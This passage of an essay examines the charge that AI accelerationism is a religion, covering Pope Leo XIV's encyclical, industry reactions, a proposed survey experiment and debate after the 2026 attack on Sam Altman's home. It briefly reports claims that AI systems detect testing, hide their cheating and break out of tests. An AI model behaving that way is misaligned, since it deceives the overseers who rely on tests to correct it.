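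The Church clearly reached this idea from its own theology. It has condemned idols since its beginning and needed only to add a new example. Unlike the counter-charge, the note warns anyone who looks to AI for fulfilment, whether an engineer or a lonely person with a chatbot, and it doesn't take sides between accelerationists and safety advocates.

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. The encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, was about 42,300 words long. Leo had signalled his interest in AI a year earlier, two days after his election, when he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII. Leo XIII's letter *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the industrial revolution, and Leo XIV thought AI was bringing another industrial revolution.

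The encyclical reflects that concern. Leo writes that work is a requirement of the human condition as well as a source of income, and that a society where only a few people have jobs risks forcing the rest into inactivity. He also insists that AI systems are not human, because they have no bodies or experiences and don't know from within what love or friendship means.

Leo's best-known religious image is from Genesis. He asks everyone to "abandon the construction of yet another Tower of Babel" and work for the common good, in a passage Newport quotes in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*. The accusation is pride rather than idolatry, since the builders of Babel wanted to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, not to worship their tower. An atheist who thinks the labs are reckless can accept that comparison without believing that anyone there has a religion.

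Rationalist readers looked for signs of their own influence in the encyclical and found few. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong post *RTMH Pope Leo’s Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, thought Leo had taken his remark that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The reader was sorry that nothing else in the book had made an impression. But the metaphor may have come from Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had been saying much the same thing about AI systems for years and spoke at the presentation of the encyclical.

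Someone in the same discussion complained that Leo avoids the question of human extinction. One commenter suspected that his reason is theological, since the end of humanity has to be compatible with the Second Coming. Nuclear war might fit that belief, but a machine takeover is harder to reconcile with it. This is a guess about the pope's motives, but it identifies a real problem for safety advocates who hope religious leaders will become allies. A Christian can agree that people shouldn't make an idol of AI or build another Babel, and still think God won't let a computer end humanity.

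### How AI's builders received the encyclical

Olah's presence suggests that Leo didn't regard the labs simply as idolaters. *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026), an Associated Press report on the event, includes a photograph of the pope greeting Olah. According to Cade Metz's New York Times report, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, Leo hoped for dialogue between religion and technology and included Olah as a symbol of it.

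Olah used part of his seven minutes to complicate the pope's account of AI. He said Anthropic's researchers find evidence of introspection in their systems, and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. The word "functionally" matters because a state can play the role of fear without anyone feeling afraid. The two men were at least disagreeing about something researchers can investigate.

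In San Francisco, Jeremy Nixon of AGI House was unimpressed. He told Metz that the encyclical read like one of the many policy documents that think tanks pass around, and that Silicon Valley noticed the event only because the pope had invited Olah. He said the Church couldn't have a position on AI "because they don't understand it". Nixon had compared AI to the Second Coming, so the charge of idolatry fit him about as well as anyone in the industry, but the encyclical had no visible effect on him.

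David Sacks, an investor who had served as the White House's AI adviser, responded to Pope Leo's call for regulation by asking how anyone would stop governments from using regulatory powers to censor and monitor their citizens. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, welcomed Leo's proposal that patents, data and infrastructure should be shared widely. Both were responding to his policy proposals, and neither mentions Babel in the remarks Metz quotes.

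Metz described the industry's response as fairly muted, and others had the same impression. LA Catholics' *Silicon Valley's reaction to pope's encyclical* (2026) features Father Philip Larrey, a philosopher who knows both the Vatican and Silicon Valley well, and its headline ends "I don't think it's on their radar". *Letters from Leo*, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, reported in *'The Grand Humbling'* that the men who own AI had said nothing.

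The newsletter also lists conservatives who did speak about the encyclical, and they disagreed. Doug Burgum, a member of Trump's cabinet, and Raymond Arroyo, a Catholic television host, criticized it, while Vice President JD Vance, also a Catholic, praised it. Since even conservative Catholics were divided about a letter from the pope, a psychologist who makes a similar argument at a conference is unlikely to unite conservatives.

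All these reactions date from the first days after the letter appeared. Encyclicals often influence people slowly, through sermons, schools and universities, and the letter may also have persuaded people in the industry who did not tell reporters.

### Softer executives and worried voters

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, thinks AI executives changed their tone in the spring of 2026. He also makes a version of the counter-charge, saying the industry has cast itself as both priest and prophet, trying to appease the digital deity it imagines it has summoned while warning everyone else of the deity's wrath.

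Newport gives two examples of the change. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it "lazy" for executives to blame layoffs on AI, and said they did it to sound smart. Altman admitted he had been "pretty wrong" to predict that AI would automate large numbers of jobs.

Neither example has much to do with religion. Huang was criticising other executives, which doesn't show that he had softened his own language. Altman did retreat, but from a forecast about employment. Newport himself suspects that both men were limiting damage to their public image more than changing their minds. That seems the most likely explanation. Telling people they are about to lose their jobs is a poor way to win customers or voters, and both men could have realised that without hearing the counter-charge.

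A better candidate for religious influence appears earlier in the same essay. Newport retells a story from Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, about a closed meeting on AI at the Vatican in the autumn of 2025. A technology leader who wasn't Catholic came to an optional Mass on the first morning. He said his industry was building something that would change life as we know it, and he wanted to keep in touch with "what humans have always cared about". Newport found this chilling and took it as evidence of the industry's religious fervour, but it could equally show that the man was listening. Someone who goes to church to learn from people outside his profession seems easier to persuade than someone who thinks the Church can't understand AI.

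Newport's essay also shows how the argument can turn against safety advocates. He agrees that the AI industry behaves like a religion, whether he took the idea from others or reached it by himself. He concludes that executives should stop posing as "solemn x-risk sages" ("x-risk" means existential risk) and build useful products. He thinks this pose has harmed the public by making people fear catastrophe. The counter-charge has therefore made him take the warnings less seriously.

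General opinion polls on AI can't show whether the counter-charge persuaded anyone. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited, but an increase in concern wouldn't show what caused it. People also hear about lost jobs, rising electricity prices and AI systems that break out of their tests, all of which were in the news in 2026. Suppose that concern rises by ten percentage points, and that 3% of the public has heard anyone call accelerationism a religion. Even if the argument persuaded all of them, it would account for at most three of the ten points. A useful poll would first ask people whether they had heard the argument.

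### An experiment that would test it

A survey experiment could answer most of the question fairly cheaply. Everyone would first read the same short warning from a scientist that a superintelligence could escape human control. The researchers would then randomly assign people to five groups.

| Group | What people read after the warning |
|---|---|
| Warning only | Nothing more |
| Cult charge alone | An investor says that people who give such warnings belong to an apocalyptic cult |
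| No reply | The same charge, and a line saying that the scientist declined to comment |
| Counter-charge | The same charge, and the scientist's answer that the investor preaches a techno-religion of his own |
| Rebuttal | The same charge, and the scientist's evidence about how AI systems behave in tests |

Comparing the first two groups would show how much damage the cult charge does. If it does none, advocates don't need to answer it. The "no reply" group matters because people may take silence as a sign of guilt or of dignity, and advocates deciding whether to answer Andreessen need to know which.

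Afterwards, everyone would answer separate questions about whether the scientist's warning deserves a hearing, whether they trust the heads of AI companies, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they support limits on AI. The foreign-policy experiments suggest that the counter-charge would make people more willing to hear the warning and perhaps lower their trust in the companies. It would be surprising if the counter-charge also raised their estimates of the risk of catastrophe as much as the rebuttal did, and that would be good evidence that it persuades people of claims it doesn't support.

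The sample would have to be large. To detect a difference between two groups, researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Each group then needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that give a particular answer. If support for limits on AI is 50% in one group and 55% in another, n is about 1,560, so five groups need roughly 7,800 people. An effect as large as the 18 points in the foreign-policy experiment would need fewer than 120 people in each group, but it would be rash to plan for one.

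The researchers should recruit additional religious conservatives and show half of them a version in which a pastor makes the counter-charge instead of the scientist. They should also ask everyone the same questions again a month later, because a clever retort may impress people briefly without changing what they want their government to do.

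## Did it make the debate worse?

A debate gets worse if the people in it answer each other's arguments less often, treat each other with more hostility or spend more time guessing at motives, or if people outside it get hurt. An observer could check for each of these, though they don't always occur together. For example, a rude reply may still answer the other side's argument.

The debate about AI was bad-tempered long before anyone made the counter-charge. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a safety advocate recalls that between about 2015 and 2020 numerous fellow advocates were "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks fears of extinction are misplaced. The advocate thinks LeCun's public comments on the subject have since got much worse, and blames many of his opponents for lowering the quality of the discussion around him. So the counter-charge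 can't have started the decline, but it may have added to it. Two episodes in 2026 give some idea of how much.

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that before dawn on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Less than an hour later, they say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors accuse him of travelling to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He allegedly carried kerosene, a lighter and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" that seemed to list other AI executives,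 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in May, but his public defender blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

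His links to the campaign against AI are also in dispute. He reportedly posted on a Discord chat server run by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no formal role. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a polemic against the doomers, says he held six "community roles" there. Both may be true, since a Discord role can be just a label beside a username.

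Moreno-Gama's username, "Butlerian Jihadist", is the only thing in the published evidence that sounds religious. It refers to the holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. A name from a popular novel is weak evidence, and there is no sign that he had heard the counter-charge. The writings that officials have quoted are about extinction. Still, the username ought to worry anyone who uses the counter-charge in Miller's form, because a disturbed listener who hears that the labs are building a false god might decide that he has a duty to destroy it.

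### Who gets the blame for a firebomb?

Supporters of the industry almost immediately blamed the people who warn about AI. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that doomers needed to take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". Andreessen went further in his post about an "apocalypse cult" and said its proselytizers were legally as well as morally responsible for their followers' violence.

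Andreessen's claim depends on the word "cult". Charles Manson, whose photograph Andreessen attached, went to prison for murders that his followers committed on his instructions. The comparison works only if Yudkowsky directs his readers in a similar way. Moreno-Gama had cited Yudkowsky's influence, but a writer can influence a reader without giving him orders, and Yudkowsky had told his readers for years not to use violence.

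Some people on X answered that AI executives had predicted disaster too, and there were many examples. In 2015 Altman, the victim of this attack, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" (quoted in Mother Jones, 2026). This "you too" argument doesn't involve religion. It is fair because, if predicting extinction amounts to incitement, Altman had been doing it for a decade.

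A milder version of the complaint deserves more attention. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* asks people to tone down their language, and mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, as an earlier case in which fear of AI played a part. It also states as fact that Moreno-Gama's belief in extinction led him to attack Altman. No court had established that, and a defence of acute psychosis makes it harder to say what his beliefs contributed. But the general advice, which some safety advocates also gave, doesn't depend on his case.

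One of them was Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. Covarrubias called the attack horrifying and thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he added that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so the community has to keep working to prevent radicalisation. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, condemned the attack as immoral and useless. He told his own side to stop calling people at the labs evil or murderers, and to stop saying that the labs had brought violence on themselves. He thought people could still say that building superintelligence will kill everyone, if they believed it, because that is a claim about cause and effect.

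That distinction would improve the debate if both sides kept to it. On the accelerationist side, Andreessen's manifesto also fails to keep to it when it refers to murder.

### What Yudkowsky said about accelerationists

News reports said that Yudkowsky put some of the blame on accelerationists, but his accusation in his own essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), is narrower. He says that some accelerationists had been trying to goad people like him into violence, before and after the attack. He adds that others on their side objected, and that "we are observing bad apples and not a bad barrel".

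Mowshowitz collected examples of the goading. One person asked an activist why she didn't go and bomb a data centre if stopping AI was so important. Another wrote that people who believed the extinction warnings but refused to be violent were cowards. A third told them to have the courage of their convictions or shut up. Mowshowitz describes a trap in which anyone who supports violence is a monster whom society must stop, and anyone who condemns it is dismissed as not really believing the warnings.

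Behind the taunts is a real question, which Jordan Shatal puts more politely in an essay summarised by The AI Daily Brief, asking what moral framework would let you only write op-eds if the threat were truly existential. Yudkowsky answers that violence wouldn't work. If somebody stopped one executive or company, others would buy the same chips and carry on. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He thinks only an international ban, enforced everywhere, would help, and that violence makes a ban less likely by turning the public against the people who want one. He compares the taunters' reasoning to the idea that a parent desperate enough about a child's cancer must start killing puppies.

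A reader replied that the argument about puppies misses the point, because an attacker probably thinks that Altman is helping to cause the danger and that removing him would buy time. That seems right about an attacker's psychology, but Yudkowsky's claim that violence discredits the cause still answers the objection. Another reader doubted the historical evidence for that claim, since violent movements that succeed often get to rewrite their own history. This part of the exchange wasn't bad by the standard of engagement with arguments, since people were debating what was true days after a firebombing.

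Yudkowsky's account of the taunters' motives is weaker. He guesses that some part of their brains has considered that somebody might act on the taunts and found this acceptable because violence would help their side, and he calls them sociopaths. But several of the messages that Mowshowitz quotes look more like attempts to prove that doomers are insincere than attempts to get anyone killed. Posting such taunts in the week of an attack is reckless, and recklessness seems enough to explain them.

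The counter-charge is missing from all this and had very little to do with whatever went wrong in April 2026. Yudkowsky accuses some accelerationists of provoking violence, not of having a religion. The cult charge, however, was central to the quarrel from the first day.

It also doesn't explain the harm to people outside the debate. A few days before the attack on Altman, somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had backed a plan for a data centre in his district. Gibson said he found a note under the doormat reading "No data centers". A group at Princeton that tracks political violence counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres. Residents who oppose data centres mostly complain about noise and electricity bills, and can be angry about those without any theory about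 false gods.

### The machine god changes sides

The counter-charge played a larger part in September 2026, but in a way safety advocates would not have wanted. Miller had accused the industry of worshipping superintelligence, and he did so because he wanted its work stopped. Sankar made much the same accusation with the "machine god" remark on Fox News, but used it as a reason to discount the warnings.

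Joe Lonsdale, the investor who had found e/acc to be a cohesive framework, reportedly took a similar line that month. According to a paraphrase of his remarks, he described the AI scare as a campaign by Silicon Valley atheists who believe they have created a god. A paraphrase can easily sharpen what someone said, so Sankar's recorded words are better evidence that an accelerationist was using this accusation against people who warn about AI.

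The phrase "machine god" changed sides because it implies that somebody has an inflated idea of AI, without specifying who. A listener who thinks the builders have that idea may want to stop them, but one who thinks AI is ordinary software will conclude that there is nothing to stop. Safety advocates who use the phrase rely on their audience to share their view of what AI can do, which Sankar disputes.

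People can at least use evidence to argue about Sankar's claim that the prophecies have no technical basis. Yudkowsky, for example, writes that the newest systems usually detect when someone is testing them and may try to hide their cheating, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. Sankar might reply that a program can find flaws without wanting anything, or that the same ability helps defenders repair them. Either reply would give a legislator useful information. A dispute about which side worships the machine doesn't help a legislator decide whether to restrict access to it.

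### A Christian defence of AI

Some people in the industry have answered the charge of idolatry without making the same charge against their critics. In January 2026 Will Manidis, an AI entrepreneur and a Christian, published an essay about why Boston had failed as a centre of technology. He blamed taxes and regulation, but he saw an underlying cause in the growing belief among the city's elites that rapid technological change was unsettling or even dangerous. He warned that the whole industry would end up like Boston unless it could explain why innovation is "a moral imperative".

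He told Mother Jones that the industry lacked "a coherent apologetic". Apologetics is the Christian tradition of defending the faith to outsiders by reasoned argument. Mother Jones reports that several wealthy Christians in technology are trying to supply such a defense for the industry, including Peter Thiel, Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz and Trae Stephens of the weapons company Anduril. They argue that progress is itself a moral good, so Christians have an obligation to embrace technology.

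This is a better reply to Miller than "you too", because it disputes his premise. A Christian can build a hospital without worshipping it, and may think that God wants people to build them. Whether AI is an idol then depends on how people regard it and what they use it for. But Mother Jones, which is hostile to these investors, also describes them as presenting technology as something like a saviour, "even a Christlike messiah". The comparison is the magazine's own wording, but if it is fair, the investors have conceded Miller's accusation while trying to answer it.

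Other Christians have reached the opposite conclusion. Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and convert to Orthodox Christianity, presents technology as a half-conscious force hostile to God and humanity in his 2025 bestseller *Against the Machine*. He and the investors share a faith, but appealing to it can't settle how dangerous AI is. A machine that killed everyone wouldn't be progress, so even if progress is a duty, somebody still has to show that a particular machine is progress.

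The religious defense of investment also invites suspicion about motives. Greg Epstein told Mother Jones that these investors are trying to "imbue wealth with meaning", and calling investment a Christian duty is convenient for them. Manidis's own list of what Americans dislike about AI includes wasted water, higher power bills and scams aimed at their grandparents. The industry could address those complaints without theology, by using less water and stopping the scams.

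### The case for discussing strange beliefs

Maréchal makes the best case that talk of an "AI cult" does some good. She writes that when Elon Musk's SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch rested on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. The company is now worth more than $2 trillion. Officials and journalists accept as settled fact the conclusion that AI will transform everything, but ignore the odder beliefs that go with it, such as the hope of uploading one's mind or creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. These seem "too bizarre to be discussed in polite company", at least in Washington and Brussels.

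Maréchal thinks the silence continues because people who work on technology policy assume that if the beliefs mattered, somebody important would already be talking about them. She includes herself in this criticism, since until 2025 she didn't see why she should waste her time debating "kooks". She changed her mind because she thinks they are now in power.

I think she is right about part of this. If someone who controls a powerful company hopes that machines will replace human beings, the public has an obvious interest in knowing it, even if the subject is embarrassing. Asking him about it isn't a personal attack, because his beliefs are the best evidence of what he is trying to do. It is useful for reporters to ask chief executives whether they want humanity to have a successor, and fewer would know to ask without critics who insisted on describing these beliefs.

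Maréchal's argument gets weaker when she moves from what people want to what they predict. She treats the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time as a conclusion rooted in strange beliefs. Some people did reach it that way, but an economist could reach it from productivity figures, and refuting mind uploading wouldn't make it false. She also describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent" beings, which is much more than most definitions require. A reader who dismisses that fantasy hasn't considered whether AGI in the usual sense is possible, or what it would do to people.

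Her tone is also a problem. She calls the beliefs "bonkers" and the believers a cult, and joins others in using the term "technofascism". She reports that some of her colleagues in civil society find the acronym TESCREAL off-putting, and is willing to use other terms. But "cult" is likely to put off more people than the acronym, including engineers at the labs who have doubts, and it gives their employers an easy excuse not to reply. Lazar similarly complains that Gebru and Torres are too polemical for scholars to engage with.

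She could drop the insult and keep nearly everything valuable in the article. She could write, "This company has told investors that it is close to building superintelligence, and its founder expects AI to be smarter than all of humanity within five years." That is alarming enough, and a company spokesman would have to answer it.

### What researchers have measured

Measuring whether the debate has got worse is harder than collecting rude posts. In *The Stories We Govern By*, a paper for a conference on AI and ethics, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text from each of three groups: a statement of the problem by Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute. They examined what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, how the text presents science, and whether people can still change course.

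Oldenburg and Papyshev found that Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen and Gebru's institute all treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy. Yudkowsky's institute wants a global "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets, and Gebru's institute wants research led by the communities that AI affects. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such stories can narrow the choices that governments consider, and they would prefer regulators to watch how systems behave in use and adjust the rules as they learn. They also note that Andreessen often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

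This is a close reading of three documents, and the researchers call it a snapshot. It can't show whether hostility rose or fell, and they say they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers. It is still relevant because Andreessen's insults in that text are political, which shows that he could dismiss his critics without calling them a cult.

The same is true of much of the abuse since. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* describes the reaction to a month-long residency for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. Andreessen called the inner circle of doomers a "Berkeley lifestyle grift", and Verdon called the project evil. Clarke would side with the accelerationists if he had to choose, but he thinks their enthusiasm feels "vaguely psychopathic". At least he gives a reason that someone could dispute. He argues that powerful inventions such as gunpowder and the printing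 press led to many deaths, so anyone who promotes AI without much thought for the consequences is implicitly accepting more deaths.

A researcher could measure the decline by adapting an existing method. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law, which shows that a large set of documents by rival groups can be analysed systematically. The researcher could collect public replies from before and after June 2023, remove the dates, and ask readers to mark which ones address the opponent's argument and which attack the opponent's character or motives. The researcher would then need to compare disputes where somebody made the counter-charge with similar ones where nobody did, because a simple comparison of 2022 with 2026 would mostly reflect the increase in money and fear around the subject.

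### Cause or symptom?

The order of events suggests that the counter-charge is mainly a symptom of an already hostile debate. Andreessen's cult charge and the rudeness to LeCun both came before most versions of the counter-charge now in circulation. But the counter-charge could still have made the debate worse, even as a reply.

A better test is to imagine the two episodes without the counter-charge. The April 2026 episode would hardly have changed. Andreessen would still have posted his picture of Manson, Krishnan would still have blamed the doomers, and the taunts would have been the same. In September, Sankar might not have had the phrase "machine god", though he may not have got it from his opponents anyway. He would still have had "doomsday cult", which Andreessen had been using in one form or another for three years.

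I think the counter-charge did some harm, but not much. It helped make religion an acceptable subject for both sides, and it used up attention that safety advocates could have given to evidence about what AI systems do. Miller's version probably did the most damage, because he told a political movement that the other side were apostates, whom people don't usually negotiate with.

Mowshowitz suggests a rule that would have prevented most of it. He asks everyone to accept that people who say they fear extinction mean it, and that people who say they don't are mostly telling the truth too, even if their reasons seem stupid or self-serving. He allows exceptions when there is strong evidence of bad faith. Under this rule, the two sides could still ask each other what evidence would change their minds.
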